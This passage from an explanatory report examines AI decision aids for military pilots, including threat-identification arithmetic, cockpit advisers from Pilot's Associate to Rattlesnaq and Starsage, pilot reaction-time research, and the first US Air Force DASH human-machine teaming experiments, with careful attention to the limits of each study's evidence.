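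These were favourable conditions, because the training and test pulses came from the same receiver channel and session. A classifier might have learned quirks of the receiver or of that day rather than of the transmitters. To let researchers test for this, White and colleagues also recorded the transmitters the next day, and again after heating them on a hot plate. They have not yet reported how well classifiers trained on the first session do on the others. They built the dataset partly because public recordings of radar signals are scarce, which is also why outsiders can say little about military classifiers.

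Bayesian methods have their own version of the problem. Farrell illustrates it with a patient who sees two doctors. One is 99% sure of migraine, the other is 99% sure of allergies, and both give stroke the remaining 1%. Stroke is the only diagnosis that both allow, so multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the total to 100% makes stroke certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Two sensors that disagree about an aircraft could produce a confident "hostile" in the same way. Farrell prefers a method that doesn't rescale, which gives stroke 0.01% and assigns the other 99.99% to the possibility that the true answer is not on the list.

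That is a useful warning, but it doesn't rule out Bayes' rule, because the absurd result comes from the zeros. If each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a chance of just 0.1%, the combined probability of stroke would fall to about 5%. Designers can also add a category for everything else, and the list of aircraft types in Bodenmüller ends with "other air target". They then have to estimate how an unknown aircraft's signals would look, which is largely guesswork. Strong disagreement between sources may mean that the list is incomplete, but it may also come from a faulty sensor or a report that belongs to another track. The standard process therefore checks for conflicts between sources and shows them to the operator.

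### What makes a contact a threat

A fighter identified as hostile but flying home with no missiles left matters less than an unidentified aircraft heading straight for the crew. Work on threat evaluation usually looks at three things, which the textbook *Distributed Data Fusion for Network-Centric Operations* calls capability, intent and opportunity. Capability is what the contact could do, given its type and weapons. Intent is what it seems to be trying to do, which the software has to infer from its behaviour. Opportunity depends largely on how soon the contact could attack and how long the crew has to respond.

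The oldest way of combining these is with rules. Bhutia and colleagues take three from fighter tactics. Roughly, a contact is attacking if the distance is shrinking, its nose points towards the crew's aircraft and, when behind, it is flying in broadly the same direction. The software then combines this result with the contact's type. An attacking fighter is labelled hostile. An attacking airliner is labelled suspicious, as is a fighter that isn't attacking. The main attraction of rules is that a crew can follow the reasoning. In tests, the software classified intent correctly 93% of the time. However, the correct answers came from the same rules and the same simulation, so the figure mostly shows that the software can reproduce its own definitions, and can't show that the rules detect what a real pilot intends. The simulation also left out deception, and an enemy who knows the rules could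 approach with the nose pointed slightly away.

Intent can also change in seconds, unlike an aircraft's type. When the software kept adding new evidence about intent to the old, its accuracy fell to 85% because its early conclusions persisted. Bhutia and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by restarting the assessment whenever new evidence clashed strongly with the old.

Another approach is a weighted score, for which someone has to choose the weights. Sahni and Das (2026), in *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process*, use a common technique for ground-based air defence. Experts compare six factors (range, speed, altitude, lethality, intent and angle of attack) two at a time, which takes 15 judgements, and a formula turns the answers into weights. People's judgements are not always consistent. In one of the paper's tables, altitude counts three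 times as much as range, and range twice as much as speed, so altitude should count six times as much as speed, but the table gives it nine times as much.

This step strongly affects their sample ranking, which gives angle of attack 38% of the weight and intent less than 1%. A ballistic missile ranks first out of nine kinds of target, and a single fighter ranks eighth, below the category "other". Yet the expert rules in the same paper rate a fast, low fighter at close range as a high threat. The simulation is too crude to judge real military systems by, but it shows that a ranking with scores to four decimal places can contradict the experts whose judgments it is based on.

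Probabilistic networks handle missing information better than rules do. According to *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, early expert systems had no good way to handle uncertainty, and Bayesian networks became the main technique after their invention in the mid-1980s. A Bayesian network links causes to the signs they tend to produce. For example, hostile intent makes an aircraft more likely to approach directly and to be guiding a missile with its radar. When one sign appears, the software raises the probability of hostile intent, and with it the probability of the other signs. If the altitude is missing, the software averages over the possible altitudes, whereas a rule that needs the altitude can't run. Johansson and Falkman (2008), in *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*, reviewed the methods and parameters in use and chose a Bayesian network because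 it can handle missing information. However, experts or data have to supply a probability for every link.

Some researchers want the software to learn the weights. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Threat Assessment*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) call the choice of priorities the core difficulty. They train a neural network in game scenarios to rank enemy units. Designers no longer have to set each weight by hand, but they still have to decide what earns a reward in the game. If the game deducts more points for losing an aircraft than for losing the target on the ground, the network will learn to rank threats accordingly.

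### How an identification error changes the ranking

A very simple score shows how identification feeds into the ranking:

score = probability hostile × urgency

Contact A has one flag, so its probability of being hostile is 0.28. It is close, so its urgency is 1.0. Contact B has two flags and a probability of 0.88, but it is further away, so its urgency is 0.5. Multiplying probability by urgency gives A a score of 0.28 and B a score of 0.44, so B ranks first. If new evidence raises A's probability to 0.50, its score rises to 0.50 and A moves ahead of B.

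The order can also reverse without any new evidence. Suppose an intelligence officer raises the assumed share of hostile contacts in the area from 2% to 5%. One flag now gives A a 0.50 probability of being hostile, and two flags give B 0.95. A scores 0.50 and B about 0.48, so A moves to the top of the list, and the pilot may never see the assumption that changed.

Errors carry over in the same way. If B's two flags came from the same faulty emitter file, its true probability is still 0.28 and its score should be 0.14, half of A's. The software would have drawn the pilot's attention to the wrong aircraft. A check of the ranking software alone would miss the error, because the arithmetic would be correct. A list that shows only the order would also hide how close the scores were.

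The urgency figures are choices as well. If the designers had given B an urgency of 0.3 instead of 0.5, A would have come first from the start. They can base these figures partly on measured times. The formula also leaves out how much harm each contact could do. Suppose that, as in the F-15C scenario, A is an escort fighter and B is a bomber heading for the ground target. With A at 0.50 and B at 0.44, the crew would deal with the fighter first. If a commander counts the loss of the target as twice as bad as the loss of the crew's aircraft, B's score doubles to 0.88 and the bomber comes first. Someone has to judge how large that factor should be, because sensors can't measure it.

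## What cockpit advisers have been built, and what do they tell the crew?

Once threats are ranked, the crew must still decide how to respond. Engineers have been trying to build software that helps with this decision since the 1980s. The best-documented early attempt is Pilot's Associate, which DARPA and the US Air Force ran from 1986 to 1992 (*A UAV Pilot's Associate*, 2009). It was meant to help pilots manage information and control the aircraft, and to give DARPA's wider computing research a practical problem to work on (Rouse and Hummel, *The Pilot's Associate*, 1987).

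### Pilot's Associate

The Pilot's Associate software was a group of expert systems, rule-based programs that encode specialists' knowledge. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes two assessors, two planners and a pilot interface. One assessor worked out what was happening outside the aircraft, and the other monitored the aircraft's own systems. The tactics planner responded to immediate threats, while the mission planner worked out how those threats affected the original plan. *The Human-Electronic Crew* (Wright Laboratory, 1992), the proceedings of a 1990 workshop, adds a sixth part, an executive that coordinated the other five.

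Lockheed demonstrated its version in a cockpit simulation in March 1988. The software dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. But it took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight, according to a history by the Good Science Project. At that rate, the two and a half minutes between detection and meeting in the F-15C scenario would have taken 15 minutes to process.

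A second demonstration, in November 1989, used a more complicated mission and less perfect sensor data. Engineers had by then rewritten some of the programs in faster languages and moved some to faster machines, but Wright Laboratory reports that the system still took about six times as long as real time. The larger set of rules probably cancelled the gain in speed. The programme's managers acknowledged that the first demonstration covered a narrow slice of a mission, chosen to show the software's breadth rather than its depth. In 1990 they were still planning the real-time trial with pilots meant to measure whether the advice was useful.

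The expert systems also sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, because each had its own objective. For example, a tactics planner might recommend turning away from a missile site while a mission planner recommended holding course to reach the target on time. Lockheed's engineers responded with a "plan and goal graph", which helped the software infer the pilot's goals and fit its advice to them.

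### Why it stayed out of the cockpit

After the 1988 demonstration, the Air Force hoped to have a system ready for aircraft within three years, but by about 1991 it was clear that this would not happen. The software could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict the aircraft's relative positions afterwards, and tactical advice depends on both. Slow computers were probably not the main obstacle, because the Good Science Project finds that hardware improved about as fast as DARPA had expected.

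Banks was the project's chief engineer at the Air Force's Wright laboratory and Lizza its programme manager. They wrote that the programme "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design". The missing technology they listed included methods for reasoning about uncertainty, modelling the pilot, and checking that a large set of rules behaves correctly. Geddes (1991) describes how Lockheed tried to check the rules using combat simulations, tests of individual software units and trials with people at the controls. Even so, Banks and Lizza expected verification to become a growing problem for the programme.

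The rules also took a lot of work to write. Two Honeywell researchers call this perhaps the largest problem in developing such a system in *The Human-Electronic Crew* (Taylor and Reising, 1995), the proceedings of a later workshop. Engineers had to write the same tactic in one form for the tactics planner and in another for the pilot interface, keep the two consistent, and revise both whenever tactics or equipment changed. A new tactical plan took about a week. Honeywell built a tool that learned plans from recordings of pilots in a simulator. Its developers reported that it cut the time to about an hour, but they tried it mainly on plans for defeating surface-to-air missile sites.

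### Successors in the United States and Germany

The US Army built on some of this work in its Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million programme for attack and scout helicopters with two crew members. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes the software that managed the cockpit displays. It tracked the crew's current tasks and changed the screens to suit those tasks. If the sensors detected an unexpected enemy, the software activated a task called "actions on contact". The map then zoomed in on the threat, and symbols for the enemy's lethal range replaced the navigation symbols.

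Some threats, such as rifle fire, don't register on any sensor, so the designers had the software infer them from the crew's actions, such as manoeuvring evasively or swinging a weapon round. A wrong inference would bring up the wrong displays, so each pilot also had four small lit buttons showing what the software currently assumed about the phase of the mission, each pilot's main task and its own main task. The pilot could correct an assumption by pressing its button.

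In early 1998, four crews of two pilots tested the system in a simulator. Each crew flew two long missions with the associate and two without it, using the same advanced sensors and targeting aids in all four. The average score on a standard workload questionnaire was 46 with the associate and 57 without it. The pilots reported that the associate sometimes switched to "actions on contact" when they had meant to fly past the threat. They could turn off any of its display functions, but all eight pilots left everything on.

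This is fairly good evidence that the associate made the work feel easier, because the sensors and automation were otherwise the same. It does not show that the crews fought better. The pilots knew which version they were flying, their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly, and Miller was still waiting for the analysis of the objective performance data.

Germany's Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA) was designed for transport crews flying low over hostile territory. *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) explains how it handled a pilot who departed from the plan. The software compared the pilot's actions with a model of what a pilot would normally do at that point, and classified any difference as a mistake or a deliberate change. If it judged the difference to be a mistake, it warned the pilot and proposed a correction; otherwise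 it updated its own plan without requiring the pilot to explain. It could also calculate a new low-level route in a few seconds, taking into account known missile sites, terrain and the aircraft's performance. The crew could accept, modify or reject the route.

Ten German Air Force transport pilots each flew three simulated missions with CAMA in 1997 and 1998 and rated it favourably for safety, efficiency and survival. Successful flights in a research aircraft followed in March 2000. Lenz and Onken do not compare the simulated missions with missions flown without CAMA, so we can't tell from the ratings how much it helped.

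### Warnings, boundaries and spoken pictures

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a US research centre, has returned to the problem of inferring what the pilot is thinking, this time with trained models. Its copilot, VIPR (Virtual Intelligent Peer-Reasoning agent), uses one neural network to estimate the pilot's beliefs and intentions and another to predict what enemy aircraft will do. VIPR alerts the pilot if they appear to have missed something critical. It can also fly the aircraft itself or direct accompanying uncrewed aircraft.

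The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL)'s *AI Copilots Set to Engage the Future of Air Combat*, published in June 2024, reports that the VIPR prototype runs in real time in a simulator after three years of development. APL was still preparing a formal evaluation with pilots, and its evidence was anecdotal. A co-leader of the project, who is not a pilot, said that he survived for about eight seconds in the simulation alone but could win with VIPR. His account doesn't show how much the alerts helped, as opposed to the software's ability to fly, and a novice has far more to gain than a trained pilot.

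Rattlesnaq, made by the Swedish company Avioniq, shows the pilot where it is safe to fly. BAE Systems has been testing it in a Typhoon fighter simulator at Warton in England. According to Stickney, in *BAE Systems Trials Avioniq’s Rattlesnaq AI to Revolutionize Eurofighter Typhoon Combat Decision-Making*, Rattlesnaq calculates a "threat boundary" from models of how enemy missiles fly and updates it as the fight develops. It also displays escape zones and recommends manoeuvres and shots.

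A simplified example shows why the boundary has to move. Suppose an enemy missile averages 1,000 m a second and can fly for 60 seconds, so it covers 60 km. A fighter flying towards it at 300 m a second covers another 18 km in that time, so the missile can hit it if launched from up to 78 km away. If the fighter instead turns and flies away at the same speed, the missile can reach it only from within 42 km. (This ignores the time needed to turn, the effect of altitude, and the fact that real missiles slow down once their motors burn out.)

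A pilot 60 km from the enemy is therefore in danger but can still escape. If the aircraft fly towards each other at 300 m a second each, they will be 42 km apart after 30 seconds, and turning away will then no longer be enough. A boundary on the display could show the pilot that time limit, which a threat list with this enemy at the top would not.

The boundary is accurate only if the enemy's missile has been identified correctly. If the missile can actually fly for 80 seconds, the escape distance is 56 km and the pilot has about 7 seconds instead of 30. Avioniq describes its method as "verifiable AI", meaning transparent algorithms whose behaviour engineers can predict. That could help engineers check the calculation, but it would not show them that the software had been given the wrong missile.

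Avioniq and BAE Systems say that Rattlesnaq will help pilots decide faster, but Stickney gives no measurement of this. The 200-fold increase in processing speed mentioned in the article refers to a new mission computer for the Typhoon, not to Rattlesnaq or the pilot's decisions.

Starsage, from the US company Raft, gives its advice by voice. It does the job of a battle manager, a person or program outside the cockpit who directs aircraft using a wider picture of the fight. In an August 2025 exercise, pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s spoke to it during their missions. They first reported their progress, and Starsage checked these reports against its sensor feed and the day's flying orders to confirm that the required aircraft were airborne. When pilots later asked about threats, it replied with a "picture call", a standard spoken summary of the aircraft in the area, and reported a heavy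 group of five adversaries. ("Heavy" is the code word for a group of three or more.)

Defence Industry Europe's *Pentagon conducts first test of AI air battle manager with U.S. pilots*, which relays a Fox News report, states that Starsage is designed to cut pilots' response times from minutes to seconds, which is the vendor's aim rather than a result from the exercise. Shubhi Mishra, chief executive of Raft, argues that pilots would respond faster because each would have a dedicated assistant, whereas a human battle manager has to serve several pilots at once. This would shorten the wait for an answer when the radio is busy, but would help less when a pilot already has the manager's attention. The report does not give the accuracy of Starsage's calls or the time human managers took to answer the same questions.

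### Advisers that answer questions about tactics

Another sort of adviser uses a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes MATE, a Brazilian tool that answers questions in plain language from tactical manuals. It runs entirely on a local computer because air forces can't send classified manuals to an outside service.

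MATE first cuts a manual into overlapping passages of 1,200 characters and converts each into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the pilot's question in the same way and finds the five passages whose numbers are most similar. A language model then writes an answer from those passages. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes the model less likely to invent an answer, provided the search finds the right text.

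Three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots evaluated the tool using five questions from one chapter of a published air combat manual, such as what advantage two fighters have over one. Three language models answered each question, and each pilot rated all 15 answers from 1 to 5. The models' averages ranged from 4.00 to 4.40. Each average comes from only 15 ratings, so the best and worst models' total scores differed by six points. Dantas treats the results as exploratory and draws no statistical conclusions about which model is better.

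The models scored lowest on a question about the weaknesses of the "fighting wing", an old formation for two aircraft. Every pilot gave every model a 3. Since changing the model made no difference, Dantas concludes that the search had probably supplied poor passages. The software also sends the model at most 4,000 characters of text, so only about three of the five passages arrive in full. If the relevant passage ranks fourth, the model may get only part of it.

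The pilots gave MATE full marks for speed compared with searching the manual by hand, but their rating was not based on measured times. A related study by Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) recorded times, but with image analysts on the ground instead of pilots. In a ten-question test on a manual for identifying electronic equipment, the software scored 8 out of 10 in 7.1 minutes. Four analysts also averaged 8, but took 26.5 minutes. The analysts worked without the software, so the study doesn't show how much faster or better they would be with it.

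Ranking live threats is a different task from answering textbook questions like these, which have fixed answers. A threat ranking depends on tracks that change every second and on what the crew most needs to protect. Because MATE receives no sensor data, it could give a pilot sound advice on how two fighters should attack one, but it couldn't detect that a second enemy had arrived.

A pilot on the ground can check MATE's answer against the manual, whereas checking a threat ranking requires knowing what the enemy was really doing. If engineers connected a language model to an aircraft's fusion software, it might describe the threats clearly. But high ratings on textbook questions would be weak evidence that it had ranked them correctly.

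### When to interrupt, and how much to explain

An adviser that waits for a question, as MATE does, won't interrupt the crew, but it can't help with a danger the pilot hasn't noticed. Asking also takes effort, and the pilot would have to type because MATE's optional voice input is currently too demanding for routine use in flight. VIPR and CAMA can offer advice unprompted, but they have to infer what the pilot knows or intends, and a wrong inference can produce a needless warning or none at all. Rattlesnaq's boundary avoids some of this difficulty because the pilot can look at it at any time, although it takes up space on a display that may already be crowded.

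The designers of Pilot's Associate wrote principles meant to limit interruptions. The software had to save the pilot more effort than it took to control. A pilot could reject a plan by doing something else, and ignoring a plan had to have a predictable result. In the same Wright Laboratory proceedings, the designers recall that pilots sometimes told an inexperienced back-seater to go "cold mike", meaning to keep working but stop talking. The designers wanted the software to recognise for itself when to be quiet.

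Taylor and Reising record that nine aircrew watched a demonstration of the Mission Management Aid, a British project, and answered questions about it. Afterwards, the designers worried that interruptions could overload pilots and decided that the software needed a better way to choose which ones mattered. The aircrew were happy for it to monitor fuel and time without reporting back, but eight of the nine wanted it to change the route only when instructed. Two were concerned that its routes didn't account for factors they would normally consider, such as the weather. Listing the factors the software used would help a pilot spot such an omission.

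Its displays also provide some early evidence about how to present danger. The aircrew found it very useful to see the predicted missile zone marked on their route, but thought a separate display of overall risk was ambiguous. They were watching a scripted scenario, not flying, so this only modestly supports Rattlesnaq's approach. A marked zone can still look more certain than it is. In the missile example, a single line at 42 km would hide the possibility that the true distance is 56 km, while a shaded band from 42 to 56 km would show it.

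An adviser can also state its uncertainty as a number. The BBC's *What will future aerial dogfights look like?* describes an adviser for close-range combat, commissioned by BAE Systems, that can warn a pilot of a 70% chance of losing a fight before it begins. Its developers say the software does this in milliseconds, which doesn't include the pilot's reaction time. The figure is reliable only if pilots who fight despite such warnings lose about 70 times in 100. The software learned by trial and error in a simulator, so its estimate may be wrong for opponents who fight differently from those it faced there. A former Royal Air Force Typhoon pilot beat the AI in the simulator.

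Giving reasons can also protect less experienced pilots. For the French Electronic Copilot project, researchers working with the aircraft maker Dassault studied pilots on low-level attack missions. When a radar threat forced them off their route near the target, novices followed the navigation system's direct heading to the target. Experts ignored it for 10 to 30 seconds while they returned to their planned approach. The heading was correct but did not account for tactics, and the display did not show this limitation.

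## How long does a pilot take to decide, and which steps can a machine shorten?

An AI copilot can save a pilot time only on the steps it takes over. Responding to a threat involves noticing a change, understanding what it means, choosing what to do, and moving the controls. If a red diamond on the display turns towards the formation, for example, the pilot has to look at it, realise that it is a fighter about to come within missile range, decide to turn, and start turning.

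Decision time covers the first three steps and ends when the pilot commits to a choice. Most published figures are response times, which also include the movement, because an observer can see an aircraft begin to turn but not the pilot's decision to turn it. The steps also overlap. In one laboratory reaction-time test, people hold down a "home" button until a light comes on, then press the button next to that light. Researchers can treat letting go of the home button as the moment of decision, but people sometimes let go early and finish choosing while the hand is moving.

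Air forces publish little about how long fighter pilots take to complete each step. Much of the available evidence comes from airline pilots, whose responses to collision warnings can be seen in radar data.

### How fast pilots follow a collision warning

Airliners carry equipment that gives the crew instructions to climb or descend when it predicts a dangerous encounter with another aircraft. According to guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), the crew has to respond within 5 seconds of the first instruction, with a vertical acceleration of 0.25 g. If the system then strengthens or reverses the instruction, the crew has to respond within 2.5 seconds, at 0.35 g.

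Before the instruction appears, the software detects the other aircraft, classifies it as a threat and selects the manoeuvre. The pilot only has to notice the instruction, understand it and move the controls, yet the standard allows 5 seconds for this. The second allowance is probably shorter because the crew is already watching the display and flying the manoeuvre.

The aircraft also takes time to respond. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, calculate that an aircraft in level flight needs 3.1 seconds at 0.25 g to reach the usual descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute. With the pilot's 5-second reaction, the total is 8.1 seconds.

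Drozdowski and Michalski of EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, used a year of radar recordings from the busiest European airspace to check how crews had responded to 1,176 initial instructions. In *What's Going On Up There?*, they report that crews had followed only 38% correctly at the first check, 8 seconds after the instruction. In 58% of cases, crews had responded too weakly or gone the wrong way. After 12 seconds, the share of instructions flown incorrectly had fallen to just under a third.

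The 8-second check is slightly too strict, because a pilot who responded exactly as the standard assumes could take 8.1 seconds and fail. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method that gives credit to pilots who are still changing direction. But slow acceleration can't explain all the failures, since crews often flew climb and descend instructions incorrectly regardless of how long the instructions lasted. Airline crews generally did better than cargo, business and military crews. The radar data updated only every 4 seconds, so the recordings can't provide an exact reaction time for any of these crews.

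Some crews may also have decided not to comply. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, note that US crews may disregard an instruction if they can see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. They cite an analysis in which 51% of US instructions came when the aircraft were already safely separated in altitude. In their own data from about 81,000 encounters, whether the instruction reversed the aircraft's current climb or descent was one of five factors that directly predicted the pilot's response. A pilot who is climbing as planned may want to know the reason for a "descend" instruction before obeying it, which takes time even though the machine has already made the choice.

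The software has to allow for this delay. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) describes a feature that reverses the instruction when one of two aircraft fails to respond correctly. A faster processor would not shorten the two intervals this feature requires, which are at least 10 seconds after the first instruction, to give the pilot time to comply, and at least 4 seconds before the aircraft are closest.

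However, automation can shorten the movement step. The FAA says some autopilots can follow the instructions themselves, and may respond sooner than a pilot but accelerate more gently. If an autopilot reacted after 1 second and accelerated at 0.15 g (both invented figures), it would reach 1,500 feet a minute in 6.2 seconds, about 2 seconds sooner than the pilot in the standard.

### Surprise, workload and fatigue

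Emergencies can slow a pilot's thinking just when time is short. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, had 26 professional pilots fly a simulated light twin-engine aircraft alone through eight short scenarios. The pilots heard a number through their headsets every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd or twice if it was even. Slower or less accurate clicks suggested the flying was taking more of their attention.

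When an engine failed, the pilots clicked 257 milliseconds later than in a normal take-off, after allowing for how startled they were, and their accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points. A stuck flap and a cargo shift each added a little over 130 milliseconds. The pilots rated how startled they were from 1 to 5, and each extra point added 49 milliseconds. Going from 1 to 5 would add about 200 milliseconds, less than the engine failure did.

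The delay also lasted longer when the pilots had to deal with the problem themselves. It faded quickly after a lightning strike, which required no action, but continued for the full 28 seconds measured after the engine failure. This suggests that workload mattered more than the initial shock. More experienced pilots slowed down less. All the pilots knew they were in a simulator, though, and a real missile would probably startle them more.

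Surprise had no separate effect on the speed of the clicks, possibly because these events were too easy to understand. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* describes an experiment by Casner and colleagues that tested how 18 pilots handled a stall, wind shear and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded more slowly and carried out the procedures less well when the event came as a surprise.

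Working out what has gone wrong may account for much of this delay. In a study of 16 pilots reported in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected*, airline pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed. Test pilots are unlikely to move the controls twice as fast, so most of the difference probably came from noticing and understanding the problem. The Flight Safety Foundation also reports on Gillen's study of startle training, in which the most important factor in a crew's success in the high-altitude scenario was whether they identified the problem.

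Fatigue particularly affects noticing. In laboratory tests of alertness, tired people respond to many signals almost as quickly as usual but occasionally fail to respond for several seconds. These lapses may not be apparent from an average reaction time. Chen and colleagues did not compare tired pilots with rested ones, so their figures don't show how fatigue would add to the effects of workload. A warning about a new threat could save a tired pilot several seconds during a lapse, but would save a rested pilot much less.

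### Choosing between buttons

The best-known formula for decision time concerns the choosing step. In the 1950s, the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman studied how quickly people respond when one of several known signals appears. They found that the time grows with the logarithm of the number of options, a relationship now known as Hick's law:

time = a + b log₂(n + 1)

n is the number of equally likely options. The constant a covers the time that doesn't depend on n, such as detecting the signal and moving a finger. The constant b is the time added whenever n + 1 doubles.

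Suppose that a is 0.20 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds. A person would take 0.35 seconds to decide with one option, 0.65 seconds with seven and 0.80 seconds with fifteen. If the law applied to air combat, an adviser that cut fifteen possible manoeuvres to one would save the pilot 0.45 seconds.

But the law describes tasks in which people know all the options in advance and each signal has one correct response, such as pressing the third button when the third light comes on. A pilot who sees an enemy fighter turn has to think of possible manoeuvres, predict how the enemy would answer each one, and decide how much risk to accept. How long this takes may have little to do with the number of options. A pilot with only two options, turning away now or pressing on to protect a target, may take longer than someone choosing among fifteen buttons.

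Hick's law is more relevant once the pilot has made the tactical decision and only has to find the right button. Cockpit designers can use it to estimate how long a menu will take to operate, but not how long the pilot will need to judge the situation.

### Acting on the first workable option

Experts under pressure often don't compare options at all. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), a study for the US Army, researchers interviewed 26 experienced firefighters about difficult incidents, most of which they had commanded. The researchers identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently, and asked how the commander had chosen.

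In over 80% of cases, the fire commander had recognised the situation as a familiar type and done what usually worked. Less than 12% of cases showed any sign that the commander had compared two or more options. The commanders estimated that 132 of the 156 decisions had taken less than a minute, but these times are rough because they came from memory, sometimes years after the fire. The researchers first looked for evidence of deliberate comparison, so they are less likely to have prompted the commanders to describe intuition.

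Klein and colleagues called this recognition-primed decision making. In an account published by the USDA Forest Service, the firefighters at first said they had never made any decisions and had simply followed procedures. The researchers found that each had quickly thought of one option, evaluated it, and gone ahead if it seemed workable.

A fighter pilot may do the same on recognising a familiar attack. If so, a longer list of options could slow the pilot down. Suppose the pilot would normally think of a suitable turn and check it in 4 seconds. If an adviser displays five manoeuvres, reading them at 2 seconds each adds 10 seconds before the pilot compares any of them. The best manoeuvre on the list would have to be much better than the pilot's own idea to be worth the delay.

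Klein and colleagues did not test such lists, and fire commanders are not fighter pilots. But they cite two earlier studies in which people trained in decision-making strategies performed better when they had enough time, with no evidence that the analytical approach helped under time pressure. This supports giving a hurried expert one good recommendation, or checking the expert's own idea. Rattlesnaq's escape boundary could do the second by showing whether the pilot's intended turn would come too late.

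Recognition works less well in unfamiliar situations. One fire, at an oil pumping station, took about a week to contain and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with. They relied on a familiar pattern in only 10 of the 22 decisions, and made many of the others in group discussions, some lasting hours. A pilot facing a new kind of weapon has no familiar response either, so a list of options might help if there is time to read it.

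A pilot's first idea can also be wrong. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that startle and surprise can lead pilots to abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. To an observer, this may look much like an expert's quick decision, but the expert has recognised the situation correctly.

One of the firefighters' stories shows how an expert may notice an error. A commander directed water at the apparent source of a house fire, but it had little effect, and the house was becoming very hot and oddly quiet. He ordered his crew out without knowing what was wrong. The fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed within a minute of his order. Klein and colleagues infer that he had noticed a mismatch between the heat, the sound and the effect of the water. A pilot could notice a similar mismatch between two sensors, but may miss it if fusion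 software has already merged their reports into one high-confidence symbol.

### A time budget

This example uses invented times to show where a machine can save the most time. Suppose a pilot takes 11 seconds to notice a contact, merge the sensor reports and identify it, then 4 seconds to choose a response and 1 second to act. The decision takes 15 seconds and the full response takes 16. Software that did the first group of tasks in 1 second would cut the full response to 6 seconds. A later version that was ten times faster would save another 0.9 seconds.

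| Step | Pilot alone | With software | With faster software |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Noticing, merging and identifying | 11 s | 1 s | 0.1 s |
| Choosing | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Acting | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Total | 16 s | 6 s | 5.1 s |

The first version saves 10 seconds, and the second saves only another 0.9. At the closing speed in the F-15C scenario, the aircraft would get about 6 km closer in 10 seconds and about 550 m closer in 0.9 seconds. Even if the computer took no time, the response would still take 5 seconds, because the pilot has to choose and act.

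The table also overstates the software's benefit because it leaves out the time the pilot needs to understand the finished picture. If the pilot needs 3 seconds to read and check it, the first version takes 9 seconds in total and the faster one 8.1. Understanding and choosing take 7 of the 8.1 seconds. A clearer display that cut the checking time from 3 seconds to 1 would save 2 seconds, more than twice the 0.9 seconds saved by the faster computer.

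Computing speed therefore matters less once human understanding is the slowest step. It matters more if the software acts without waiting for the pilot, but that also leaves less time for a human veto. When the pilot decides, designers might do better to use the extra computing power to improve accuracy, for example by testing more ways to match sensor reports to tracks. If the software labels a friendly aircraft as an enemy, the pilot could easily need more than 0.9 seconds to discover the mistake.

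## What have direct tests of AI against human decision speed found?

The US Air Force has timed people working with and without AI tools in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The participants are battle managers and planners, not pilots. They work on the ground in Las Vegas, deciding what aircraft should do, and a single problem can take them 10 to 20 minutes without AI. A pilot in the F-15C scenario has two and a half minutes between detecting the enemy and meeting it, so a large time saving in DASH does not show how much time software would save in a cockpit.

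Each DASH experiment covers a small part of command and control, which the Air Force has divided into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). In each two-week event, programmers write software for one type of choice and battle managers try it in simulated combat. Most published results come from Air Force press releases and officers' remarks, which give headline figures but not the data behind them.

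### DASH 1: finding possible actions

In the first experiment, in April 2025, software had to propose actions worth considering in response to, for example, an enemy unit or a friendly aircraft short of fuel. The actions had to be possible, useful and within the rules of engagement. Four companies and a team of military programmers built the tools, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* by Henley (2025), who writes for an Air Force public affairs office.

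US and Canadian battle managers worked through one combat scenario with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new tools. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project, reported that their average decision time fell seven-fold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate. Most of the extra solutions came from covering more problems, since the software found at most 1.5 times as many valid solutions per problem.

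The seven-fold figure includes the time people spent deciding, which makes it more relevant to a cockpit than most of the later results. But everyone did the unaided run first. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* notes that the second scenario was similar but not identical, so participants could not repeat their answers. They had still had practice at that kind of problem. If practice alone would have cut a 14-minute decision to 10 minutes, and the tools cut it further to 2, the tools would have made people five times faster, but the measured gain would still be seven-fold. Henley does not give the actual times or the number of decisions.

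### DASH 2: ten plans in eight seconds

The second experiment, in July 2025, was about choosing a weapon for an already identified target. Six companies and one military team built tools that ranked the available options, often with reasons. The best option is frequently a combination. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that a strike might need weapons on two aircraft, plus a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link, and that finding all of these takes a long time.

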